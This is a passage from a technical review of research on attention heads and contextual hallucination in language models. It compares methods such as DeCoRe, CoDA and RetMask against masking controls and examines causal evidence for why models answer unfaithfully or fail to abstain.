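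Bar-Shalom and colleagues then tested the trained detectors on ten new combinations of dataset and model in which the models answered from memory, without a source document. The mean AUROC was 0.677, close to the 0.694 on RAGTruth, while token probability alone scored 0.538. The models and questions were different, so the two averages are only roughly comparable. Still, the detectors worked about as well without a document, so they can't rely only on how much the model attends to one. The attention patterns they learned on RAGTruth may partly reflect something more general, such as how a model attends when it is uncertain.

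## Can the same heads be used to make answers more faithful?

Lookback Lens only chooses among a model's continuations, but five other methods use attention heads to change the model's predictions. DeCoRe, AARF and CoDA do this while the model writes, and RHIO and RetMask do it by training the model. All five improve at least some scores, but these gains alone don't show that the chosen heads are responsible. The controls matter as much as the gains, because contrasting a model with any damaged copy of itself might also help.

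### Contrasting a model with its masked copy

Gema and colleagues built DeCoRe (Decoding by Contrasting Retrieval Heads) on their masking experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For every token, DeCoRe runs the model twice, once intact and once with its top retrieval heads masked. It then favours tokens that are more likely in the intact model than in the masked one. If a token *v* has probability $p(v)$ in the intact model and $q(v)$ in the masked one, its new probability is

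$$p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\ln p(v) - \alpha \ln q(v)\right] = \frac{p(v)^{1+\alpha}}{q(v)^{\alpha}}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how much the masked model counts. At zero, the intact model's prediction stands.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model gives the document's answer a probability of 0.4 and the remembered answer 0.5, so that it would normally write the remembered one. The masked model, which draws less on the document, gives them 0.1 and 0.8. At a strength of 1, their scores are

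$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.1} = 1.6, \qquad \frac{0.5^2}{0.8} \approx 0.31$$

The document's answer is now about five times as likely as the remembered one.

Gema and colleagues set the strength at each step to the entropy of the intact model's prediction, $-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$, so the contrast is stronger when the prediction is less certain. In the example, if a third token has the remaining 0.1, the strength is 0.94, and any strength above 0.12 reverses the choice.

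The rule helps less with confident errors. Suppose the intact model gives the remembered answer a probability of 0.9 and the document's answer 0.1, while the masked model gives them 0.97 and 0.03. Reversing the choice would take a strength of 1.7, but the rule sets the strength to the entropy, which is only 0.33.

A strong contrast can also promote an unlikely token if that token is much less likely in the masked model. At a strength of 1, a token with a probability of 0.01 in the unmasked model and 0.00001 in the masked model would score 10, which is higher than both answers in the first example.

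A fixed strength can raise or lower factual consistency, depending on its value. On the XSum summaries, the factual consistency score (factKB) rose from 47.6 at a strength of zero to 67.5 at 1, then fell to 31.3 at 8. A strength of −0.5, which moves the prediction towards the masked model, gave 28.2. The entropy rule seems to matter less, since a fixed strength came within about two points of it on both XSum and NQ-Swap in the main results.

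### DeCoRe against context-aware decoding

An earlier method, context-aware decoding, also contrasts two predictions, but it removes the document instead of masking heads. The table compares the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column shows DeCoRe with the same number of randomly chosen heads masked instead. MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction when a memorised phrase favours a different answer, and IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words.

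| Task | Heads masked | Unmodified | Context-aware decoding | DeCoRe | DeCoRe, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (altered passage) | 10 | 60.6 | 74.2 | 66.1 | 59.7 |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 10 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 69.3 |
| MuSiQue, with passages and reasoning | 10 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| XSum, factual consistency | 90 | 47.6 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 59.0 |
| MemoTrap | 90 | 65.9 | – | 74.1 | 66.9 |
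| IFEval | 10 | 70.2 | – | 68.4 | 68.5 |

On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding gained 13.6 points and DeCoRe gained 5.5. Context-aware decoding also did better on this test with the three other models that Gema and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that context-aware decoding compares the model with a version that doesn't see the document at all, whereas a model with ten retrieval heads masked still gives the substituted answer 43% of the time. In those cases DeCoRe may lower the right answer's score because the masked model also predicts it.

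DeCoRe and context-aware decoding were about equal on XSum, and DeCoRe did better on MuSiQue. DeCoRe also works when there is no separate document to remove. Context-aware decoding needs one, so it has no scores for MemoTrap and IFEval.

Gema and colleagues tested DeCoRe with 10 to 100 heads masked, and the table gives its best score for each task. These scores came from different settings, so they somewhat overstate its performance. With ten heads masked, the XSum score was 57.5 instead of 66.1. With 90 masked, the IFEval score fell to 59.9, more than ten points below the unmodified model's. In the other three models, the best setting slightly raised IFEval scores, so the loss may be specific to Llama-3-8B.

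### Would any damaged copy do?

Which heads are masked clearly matters on NQ-Swap, Natural Questions and MuSiQue with reasoning. With ten random heads masked, DeCoRe did not improve scores on any of the three. Masking more random heads helped only on NQ-Swap, by at most 1.6 points, and on MuSiQue, by at most 0.6, compared with gains of 5.5 and 4.6 from masking retrieval heads.

On XSum, however, masking 90 random heads raised factual consistency by 11.4 points, about three fifths of the 18.5 points that DeCoRe gained with retrieval heads. Much of the improvement in summaries could therefore come from contrasting the model with a heavily damaged copy, whichever heads are masked. On MemoTrap, masking 90 random heads helped very little, but masking 40 raised the score to 71.1, a gain more than half as large as DeCoRe's. IFEval scores fell by almost the same amount with random heads as with retrieval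 heads, so the loss probably comes from the contrast itself.

Masking retrieval heads can also lose its advantage over masking random heads when too many heads are masked in the copy. On MuSiQue without step-by-step reasoning, DeCoRe scored 62.0 with ten retrieval heads masked and 59.2 with ten random heads masked. With 100 heads masked, it scored 59.8 for retrieval heads and 61.8 for random ones, so masking 100 random heads worked almost as well as masking the best set of retrieval heads.

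Gema and colleagues also tried contrasting Llama-3-70B with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. The larger model's NQ-Swap score fell from 76.1 to 68.4 and its XSum score from 61.3 to 54.7. Contrasting it with a masked copy of itself instead raised the scores to 79.8 and 65.5. The weaker model in the contrast has to be bad at using the document. A smaller model can still read it, so subtracting its prediction may penalise correct copying.

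DeCoRe's gains on questions with passages, except on MuSiQue without reasoning, are therefore good evidence that retrieval heads carry information from the passage to the answer. Its gain on summaries only partly supports this.

### Turning heads up and feed-forward layers down

AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN) is the correction method that Sun and colleagues built on ReDeEP. It needs no second copy of the model. As the model generates each token, ReDeEP's detector calculates a hallucination score. If the score is below a threshold, nothing changes. If it is above, AARF recalculates the prediction with different weights on the components:

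$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} c_h\, \text{Attn}\, W_U + \sum_{\text{layers}} c_l\, \text{FFN}\, W_U + x W_U$$

For the copying heads, $c_h$ is a constant greater than 1. For the selected late feed-forward layers, $c_l$ is a constant between 0 and 1. All other weights stay at 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copying heads add 2.0 to the logit of the document's answer, the late feed-forward layers add 2.3 to the logit of the remembered answer, and everything else favours the two equally. Weighting the heads by 1.2 and the feed-forward layers by 0.8 changes these contributions to 2.4 and 1.84, so the document's answer now has the higher logit. This calculation leaves out indirect effects, since a stronger head output also changes what later layers compute.

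AARF is based on Sun and colleagues' view that heads usually attend to the right passage and the model loses the information afterwards. If so, strengthening the heads' signal should preserve the information more often. But if a head attends to the wrong words, AARF strengthens that signal too. In the ultrasound example, it could increase the model's confidence in weeks 20 to 32.

AARF's choice of components adds to the risk. The list of copying heads could include some that suppress what they attend to, and turning those up would have the opposite of the intended effect. AARF's formula also uses the detector's sets of heads and layers, which for Llama-3-8B would mean turning down 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers, too many for a targeted reduction of memory.

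Sun and colleagues evaluated AARF on RAGTruth and Dolly (AC) by having GPT-4o judge whether the answers produced with AARF or those from the unmodified model were more truthful. They conclude that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". These comparisons don't measure how many hallucinations remain, and an answer can be judged more truthful because it makes fewer claims. GPT-4o may also prefer an answer for its style.

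AARF uses no weakened model, so the concern about damaged copies doesn't apply directly. But the comparison has no controls that turn up random heads or turn down random layers, and none that make only one of AARF's two changes. The gain could come from either change, or from making the model more cautious whenever the detector fires. The gain is therefore weak evidence that copying heads in particular were failing.

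### Amplifying what the heads already attend to

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, also start from ReDeEP's two scores, but they change only attention. To choose which layers to intervene in, they first calculate the feed-forward score's share of the two scores combined, added up from the first layer to the current one, for each token in a set of labelled answers. They select the layers, mostly middle and late ones, where this share is large and differs most between hallucinated and faithful tokens.

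While the model generates an answer, CoDA makes three calculations in each selected layer:

1. It averages attention over all the heads and takes the context tokens that receive the most as anchors.
2. For each head, it compares every token's value vector (the content that the head would pass on from that position) with the value vectors of the anchors, using cosine similarity.
3. It rescales the average similarity to a number $s$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the head's attention to that token by a weight

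$$w = \alpha + (2 - 2\alpha)\,\sigma\big(\tau(s - 0.5)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The minimum weight is $\alpha$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes with similarity. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\tau$ is 10, the tokens most similar to the anchors get about 20% more attention, those in the middle get the same amount as before, and the least similar get about 20% less.

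The evidence CoDA amplifies is therefore just content that resembles what the heads already attend to most. It has no separate way to tell which passage answers the question, so it is unlikely to help when the heads have missed that passage. The anchors may also favour the start of a document, because more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones.

Shi and colleagues describe CoDA as encouraging other heads to behave like copying heads. But whether a head copies depends on its OV circuit, which CoDA doesn't change. If a head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, making it attend more to the right answer will lower that answer's logit further.

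They tested the method on CoFaithfulQA, a set of six question-answering datasets. They measured context recall, which is the percentage of facts in the model's answer that the retrieved text supports.

| Dataset | Unmodified | ReDeEP | CoDA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.1 |
| Natural Questions | 53.1 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| NewsQA | 60.3 | 65.1 | 68.6 | 65.2 |
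| SearchQA | 66.8 | 71.6 | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| SQuAD | 77.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| TriviaQA | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 63.6 |

CoDA improved on the unmodified model on all six datasets, by 1.3 to 14.2 points. In Shi and colleagues' results it came second on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, although they write that it came first on all six. ReDeEP only detects hallucinations, so the ReDeEP column in their results presumably refers to AARF. If so, AARF gained 3.6 to 8.1 points on five datasets and lost slightly on TriviaQA, and these are better figures for it than its original evaluation provides.

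Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare CoDA's answers with ReDeEP's. It preferred CoDA's in 56% to 61% of cases on RAGTruth and in 60% to 70% on Dolly (AC), depending on the model. Their published examples suggest some of these preferences have little to do with hallucination. In one, both answers correctly gave 1994 as the year Finland established formal relations with NATO, and CoDA's won because it added a sentence restating the year. In another, CoDA's answer won because it put quotation marks around "Optimus", the other name of the Tesla Bot.

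At least one of the examples does involve a hallucination. ReDeEP's answer to a question about cardiovascular risk misrepresented a figure of 53% for diet and included other proportions that were made up. CoDA's answer listed only the factors that had numbers in the source.

The method adds only 15% to 17% to the time per answer. Its context recall also fell less than that of the unmodified model or ReDeEP when Shi and colleagues added unrelated passages to the prompt.

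CoDA doesn't use a weakened comparison model, but its evaluation doesn't isolate the proposed mechanism either, because it compares complete methods and includes no version with random anchors or random layers. Sharpening attention around any prominent part of the text might produce some of the same gain. The results show that changing attention during generation can make answers more faithful, but not that it does so by turning other heads into copying heads.

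### Training on unfaithful text from a masked model

DeCoRe needs a masked copy of the model every time it generates an answer. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present RHIO, which uses a masked copy only to prepare training data. RHIO is for long answers based on retrieved documents, where they found that faithfulness correlates with retrieval heads.

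RHIO first masks selected retrieval heads and has the model answer questions, which produces unfaithful answers meant to resemble the model's own natural errors. It then trains the model on both faithful and unfaithful answers, using a special marker called a control token to specify which kind to write. When the trained model generates an answer, RHIO contrasts its faithful and unfaithful predictions, much as DeCoRe contrasts the intact and masked models, but without masking any heads during generation.

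Huang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the long-form part of FRONT, a collection of real users' questions. They tested the models on GroundBench, which they compiled from five existing datasets of long answers. On average, RHIO made the smaller model's answers 12.84% more faithful than other training methods did, and the larger model's 12.59% more faithful. RHIO also scored 1.74% higher than GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024.

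RHIO's results against other training methods could have several causes. Ordinary fine-tuning to use the context already did 30.84% better than RECOMP and 20.05% better than Self-RAG, two earlier methods, so learning from good examples has a large effect by itself. RHIO adds bad examples, control tokens and a contrast during generation, any of which could also contribute.

RHIO's overall gain is therefore consistent with retrieval-head errors making especially useful bad examples, but doesn't establish that they do. The decisive comparison would keep the control tokens and the contrast, but take the bad examples from a model with random heads masked. If those examples worked as well, RHIO would only show that a model benefits from learning to distinguish its normal answers from worse ones.

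### RetMask

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, made comparisons of this kind for a related method, RetMask. Their aim was to improve performance on long texts in general, not just faithfulness. The method has three steps:

1. Score the heads with needle tests and remove the retrieval heads from a copy of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this means 40 heads with a score above 0.1.
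2. Take instructions from a large collection of conversations with chatbots and discard the original replies. Have the intact model write one reply to each instruction and the masked copy write another.
3. Train the model to prefer the intact model's reply, $y_w$, over the masked copy's reply, $y_l$.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

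averaged over all the instructions *x*. Here $\pi$ is the probability of a reply under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with where the model started.

The preferred replies are what the model would have written anyway, so it has little to learn by imitating them. Any benefit has to come from the contrast with the rejected replies. When Ma and Okazaki trained Llama-3.1 on the preferred replies alone, its score on long texts fell from 46.4 to 37.3.

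They tested the models on HELMET, a benchmark of seven kinds of task with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the longest input length. "Citations" means answering with references to the right passages, and "re-ranking" means putting passages in order of relevance. In each control, the rejected replies came from a different source.

| Source of the rejected replies | All tasks | Citations | Re-ranking | Summaries | Questions with retrieved text |
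|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 27.8 | 58.6 |
| Retrieval heads masked (RetMask) | 48.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 33.5 | 59.7 |
| Same number of other heads masked | 47.2 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Random heads masked | 47.0 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 34.1 | 59.3 |
| A smaller model | 47.5 | 4.2 | 13.4 | 33.1 | 60.8 |
| Worse replies from the same model | 46.1 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 30.5 | 59.5 |

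RetMask raised the overall score by 2.3 points. Masking other heads or using a smaller model instead raised it by 0.6 to 1.1 points, so between a quarter and half of RetMask's gain could come from comparing against any weakened model.

The results vary widely by task. Re-ranking improved only with RetMask, and every control made it worse. Citations improved most with RetMask, although all the scores are very low. For summaries, masking random heads worked at least as well as RetMask, and for questions with retrieved text, the smaller model gave the best result. The evidence for retrieval heads is therefore strongest on tasks where the model must keep track of which passage is which, and weak on the two tasks closest to ordinary use of a source document.

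Training on WildChat, another collection of chatbot conversations, gave a similar pattern, with an overall score of 48.8 for RetMask and 46.9 to 47.3 for the controls. The results for other models are mixed. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, RetMask raised the score at 64,000 tokens from 25.0 to 25.6, while masking other heads lowered it to 23.2. In Qwen3-8B, RetMask raised the score at 128,000 tokens from 44.7 to 45.6, but masking non-retrieval heads raised it to 45.5. Ma and Okazaki give two figures for random heads in Qwen3, 45.9 and 45.4, one above RetMask's score and one below it. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

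They suggest that the gains depend on how concentrated retrieval is. Masking the retrieval heads produces clearly worse replies when a few heads do most of the retrieval, but when many heads share it, the rest compensate and the contrast is weak. Llama-3.1 has the most concentrated retrieval scores and gained the most. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on four models, and one model's scores are not directly comparable with the others' because it reasons before answering.

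RetMask also changed the heads it masked. In Llama-3.1, the average retrieval score of the 40 masked heads rose by 0.051 after training, compared with 0.001 for all other heads. Those 40 heads, about 4% of the total, account for roughly two thirds of the model's increase. This fits the proposed mechanism well, since training appears to strengthen the heads that were masked to produce the bad replies. However, heads that score near zero may have little room to change under any training. Measuring the same 40 heads after training with random heads masked would show how much of the increase is specific to RetMask.

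RetMask's data are easy to produce because no person or other model has to judge the replies. Ma and Okazaki compared the method with LongReward, which uses a language model as judge. With all its data, about 294,000 pairs, RetMask was clearly better. With about 10,000 pairs, as LongReward had, it scored 46.9 to LongReward's 46.7 at 128,000 tokens and slightly lower than LongReward at 64,000. Much of RetMask's practical advantage may therefore come from having more data.

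### What the masked models get wrong

The instructions in RetMask's main training set averaged only 64 tokens, so few of them can have included a long document. The masked model's replies were still bad enough to be useful for training. Ma and Okazaki describe three ways the masked model loses track of earlier text.

One error that masking retrieval heads can cause is that the model loses the name of the thing it is writing about. Asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, at No. 8 Wuke West Second Road, a model with these heads masked wrote that "Chengdu is a major chemical hub" and shortened the address to No. 8, Wuke Road. With the same number of other heads masked, the model got both the name and the address right. Ma and Okazaki saw this kind of error only when they masked retrieval heads.

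The model with its retrieval heads masked also ignores the required format. One prompt asked for a rating of a story in a fixed format with a single field called "score". The intact model complied and rated the story 20. The model without retrieval heads invented several fields and ended with a "Final Score" of 90. The format failure is less specific to retrieval heads, because the model with other heads masked also ignored the format, though it still rated the story 20.

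In the third type of failure, the model loses track of its own reasoning. On a multiple-choice question about two tables that network routers use, the masked model chose D, then wrote that the correct answer was not among the choices, and finally proposed an altered version of B. The intact model chose B and kept to it, but the right answer is A, that the forwarding table is filled from the routing table. This training pair therefore rewards a consistent answer that is wrong.

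Only some of these errors are contextual hallucinations. The shortened address is one because it contradicts the prompt. Ignoring a required format is a failure to follow instructions, and changing an answer halfway through is incoherence. Neither has to involve a statement that the source doesn't support. Like the masked model's mistakes on school mathematics problems, these errors suggest that the model has trouble using earlier text in general, not just a document.

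A method that trains or steers a model away from its masked copy therefore discourages all these errors. This may be why DeCoRe helped with MemoTrap, which has no source document. In RHIO, some of the text labelled unfaithful could be incoherent or badly formatted, so a model could learn to avoid those faults without getting better at checking its claims against a source.

The number of masked heads affects the mix of errors. When Ma and Okazaki masked more than 60 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell below 10%, from about 53% in the intact model. They chose to mask 40 because the replies were then clearly worse but not yet useless. DeCoRe got its best result on XSum by masking 90 heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B. If that model breaks down at a similar point, masking 90 heads damaged far more than its ability to read an article, which would help explain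 why masking random heads produced so much of the same gain.

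## Do ordinary unfaithful answers arise in the way that ablated ones do?

Language models invent answers when researchers mask their retrieval heads, but they also do so with every head intact. The masking experiments show that a model needs these heads to read a document. They don't show that the heads were inactive when an unmodified model went wrong, because something else may have caused the error.

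*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two causal claims. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, which researchers test by ablation. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, which they test by copying its output from a run that has the relevant information into one that lacks it. Neither test explains a failure that occurs without intervention. To explain such a failure, researchers have to start from wrong answers, find what differed inside the model, and check that reversing the difference corrects the answers.

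Correcting a model's answer by changing its internal state may not show how the model normally produces that answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example in which a model's state has three coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the output but is normally dormant. Only the third carries the difference that the model uses. A researcher could change the answer through the second coordinate, even though it plays no part in how the model normally produces the answer.

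Complete removal is also a much bigger change than a head is likely to undergo in normal use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all ablation methods on one scale, $\lambda$, by how strongly they change a component's signal. They argue that another component's response follows a straight line, $\text{own} + \gamma\lambda$, with the same slope $\gamma$ with or without ablation. On this view, apparent self-repair comes from counterweights that already oppose the signal in the intact model. If so, the line could be used to predict the effect of a small natural drop in a head's signal.

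*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds that self-repair makes a component's importance depend on which others are still available. A model with 50 heads masked may therefore rely on components that contribute little to the intact model's answers, right or wrong.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

An unfaithful answer could arise in at least four ways, each of which calls for a different repair.

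| What went wrong | What measurements should show | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The heads did not look at the relevant text | Little attention to it before the error | Directing attention to it |
| The heads read the wrong passage or words | Attention to another phrase, and head outputs that favour it | Moving attention to the right words |
| The heads read the right words, but other components outweighed them | Head outputs that favour the right answer, and other outputs that oppose it | Strengthening the heads' contribution or weakening the opposition |
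| The model answered when it should have abstained | No answer in the document, and possibly internal signs of this | Making the model more likely to abstain |

The evidence so far is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' failed needle tests, the heads attended mainly to the first token when the model made something up, which favours the explanation that they did not attend to the needle. Sun and colleagues found that the most-attended span was relevant in 77.5% of hallucinations, which suggests that the model often loses the information after reading it. Lookback Lens treats less attention to the source from some heads as evidence of faithfulness, so low attention does not always indicate an unfaithful answer.

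*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about sounds played earlier, shows how to test whether an error comes from a corrupted internal representation or from attention. If the representation is at fault, restoring it should correct the answer and changing attention should have little effect. If attention is at fault, the reverse should happen. Inserting a state from a correctly answered trial with the same kind of sound corrected the answer, but inserting one from another failed trial or from a different sound did not. However, a state from a deep layer may already contain the answer, so inserting it could correct an error whatever the cause.

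Another approach is to compare the errors. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to sort the failures that follow masking, mainly into lost coherence and lost retrieval (fluent text with missing or wrong information). Ma and Okazaki suggest that models with masked retrieval heads lose track of things partway through a reply, while other weakened models make simpler conceptual errors. By that standard, the answer with the wrong range of weeks for an ultrasound doesn't look much like a masked model's error. But they support the distinction only with examples, and a fluent answer with a wrong fact could come from any of the four causes.

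### Right values inside wrong answers

Researchers can sometimes find the right information inside a model that gives the wrong answer. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) used classifiers on hidden states to locate the relevant part of a long text and found that models often encoded its position but failed to use it.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied a simple version of the problem. A prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. Of its errors, 64% were other values from a list of about 50 candidates, and the rest were not on the list.

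For the errors where the model chose the wrong candidate, Karim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final layer's residual stream. It recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The value had reached the position where the model writes its answer, which favours the explanation that something outweighed it.

That was the highest figure in four conditions, though. With 512 tokens of filler, the model got every question wrong, and the classifier recovered the right value in 39% of the errors. When the prompt gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first, the classifier recovered it in 35% of errors with 256 tokens of filler and 12% with 512. In the harder conditions, then, the right value was usually absent from the final state, or at least not linearly decodable. In many of those errors, the model may have failed to read the value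 from the prompt.

Karim and colleagues also copied the outputs of individual layers from successful runs into failed ones. In three model families, late attention layers restored the right value and late feed-forward layers corrupted it. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' account of late feed-forward layers, although here the competing answer comes from the prompt rather than from memory.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This repair is useful, but it does little to identify the cause, because a fresh copy near the question would help whether the heads could not find the original or they found it but later layers overrode it. The models in the main experiments had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and Karim and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanisms explain errors in answering questions about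 documents.

### Evidence that influences an answer without deciding it

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use RAGTruth to study hallucinations closer to ordinary ones. They ask why a model can follow a rule in its prompt but contradict evidence given alongside it. The rules are instructions about format or selection, such as writing the answer in JSON. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

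Their basic tool is a pair of matched contexts, two prompts that differ only in the content of one span. For example, the evidence might support the year 2024 in one prompt and 2029 in the other. If *P* is the original prompt and $\tilde{P}$ the altered one, the difference between their residual streams captures the effect of the span:

$$\Delta h = h(P) - h(\tilde{P})$$

Chen and colleagues added this difference to the run with the altered prompt, at the last position before the answer. They then counted how often the model's next token changed back to the one it had produced with the original prompt. The table shows the average share of cases where this happened for the three models.

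| What they added | Rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The matching difference | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| A difference without rule or evidence content | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| A difference from a mismatched rule or piece of evidence | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The model therefore represents both rules and evidence in a form that later layers can use. The contrast is weaker for evidence, especially in Qwen, where adding the matching difference worked in 71% of cases and adding a difference without evidence content worked in 44%. These percentages don't measure how often the model answers faithfully, because adding a difference that contains "2024" can make a model write "2024" without showing how often it would do so unaided.

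To measure what the model does with the span, Chen and colleagues isolate the part of each attention update that comes directly from it. For a set of span positions *S*, the contribution to position *i* in one layer is

$$B_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \in S} a^h_{i,j}\, x_j W^h_{OV}$$

This is the usual attention formula, summed over all heads *h* but only over the span's tokens. It leaves out information that earlier layers have already moved from the span to other positions.

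If changing the span changes this contribution by $\Delta B$, the effect on a token's log-probability is approximately

$$\sum_{l,i} \nabla_{B_{l,i}} \ln p \cdot \Delta B_{l,i}$$

Each term is large only if the contribution changes a lot, the output is sensitive to that change, and the two vectors point in similar directions. The total is large only if the terms also don't cancel out. In the experiments, the change grew with depth while the sensitivity shrank, so the largest effects came from middle to late layers. Replacing only the direct contributions reproduced 86% to 94% of the evidence's effect on an answer's probability.

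Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can represent evidence, and the evidence can influence its prediction, without determining the answer. In an invented example, the wrong answer leads the right one by 5 in log-probability before the model takes the evidence into account. If the evidence shifts the difference by 3 towards the right answer, the wrong one still leads by 2.

The clearest example comes from prompts with two conflicting sources, one of them marked as primary. Weakening the primary source's contribution lowered the log-probability of its answer relative to the competing answer by 5.1 to 6.4, after subtracting the effect of a control. Yet the primary source seldom decided which answer the models preferred. They preferred its answer in only 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 20% to 26% when the prompt contained neither claim.

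### Reversing failed choices

Chen and colleagues also had models continue RAGTruth answers from just before a hallucinated fact. The intact models chose the fact supported by the document in about 62% of cases, and removing the evidence span's contribution cut this to between 8% and 14%. The prompts come from real hallucinations, but the tested models usually didn't repeat the error, so the experiment still ablates mostly successful answers.

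The more important experiment uses cases where the tested models chose the wrong token. Where the error occurred, Chen and colleagues increased the span's contribution by a weight $\beta$, where zero leaves the model unchanged. As a control for the RAGTruth cases, they used a random vector of the same length. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model then chose the right token.

| Failed choices | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 16 |
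|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence, constructed tasks | 0 | 28.2 | 43.7 | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Evidence, RAGTruth hallucinations | 0 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| RAGTruth hallucinations, random vector | 0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The differences between the rows partly reflect how much more likely the model's choice was than the right token. It was typically about 20 times as likely in the constructed evidence tasks, about 220 times in the RAGTruth cases, and about two million times for rules.

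At a weight of 4, the share of RAGTruth continuations that stated the supported fact rose from 28.8% to 57.5%, compared with 25.0% for the random vector. Some continuations stated the fact even without the intervention, presumably because the model reached it after a different first token.

These reversals are the best evidence here that heads sometimes retrieve the right information but other influences outweigh it. Multiplying the span's contribution would not favor the right answer if the heads had retrieved nothing useful from the span. However, the experiment can't distinguish weak retrieval from strong opposition, since either would leave the right token with a lower score than another token.

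The share of failed RAGTruth choices that were corrected also stopped growing, staying near a third between weights of 4 and 16. If the heads had read the right words in the remaining cases, larger weights should have corrected more of them. The heads may have read the wrong words from the span, although very large weights may also disrupt later layers. The sample appears to contain only about 80 failed choices, so the exact share is uncertain.

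Chen and colleagues estimate the weight that each correction needs. If the right token's margin is *m* (negative when it is behind) and each unit of weight initially raises the margin by *S*, the required weight is

$$\hat{\beta} = -\frac{m}{S}$$

The formula predicted the outcome in 79% of cases across rules and evidence. This figure is inflated by failed rule choices, which were easy to predict because they almost never recovered. For the constructed evidence tasks, the formula predicted that 69.9% of answers would succeed at a weight of 16, and 58.3% did.

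Correcting the factual word may also be too late, because the sentence may already be going wrong before any head needs to retrieve the number or name. When Chen and colleagues removed the evidence pathway from answers that had been faithful, the text usually changed before the model reached the fact, with a median gap of six to eight tokens. These early changes occurred where the model had nearly chosen another word anyway, and they came mostly through indirect routes that *B* leaves out.

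The study doesn't test retrieval heads in particular, because it sums the contributions of all heads. The RAGTruth cases also require a correct fact in the document that the model could have chosen, so they cover errors that replace a supported fact but not statements about things the document doesn't mention.

### Answering when the document has no answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, study questions that a model should decline to answer. They measure its initial preference by comparing the highest logit of any token that could start an answer, $z_c$, with the highest logit of 17 tokens that start an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot":

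$$\Delta = z_c - z_a$$

The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more. The margin's sign matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Of the three main datasets, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue supply passages and KUQ doesn't. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that its passage doesn't answer, this version of MuSiQue omits one of the passages needed, and KUQ includes questions with no known answer. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last two columns show accuracy in deciding whether to answer, first using the sign of the margin and then using a classifier trained on the circuit.

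| Dataset | Unanswerable questions that models answered | Accuracy with the margin | Accuracy with the circuit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 70.4% | 77.4% |

To find the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the outputs of candidate heads and feed-forward layers by adjustable gates between 0 and 1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates in one run and close them all in another. They classified components as promoting commitment if their gates stayed open despite the closing pressure, and as promoting abstention if their gates stayed closed despite the opening pressure.

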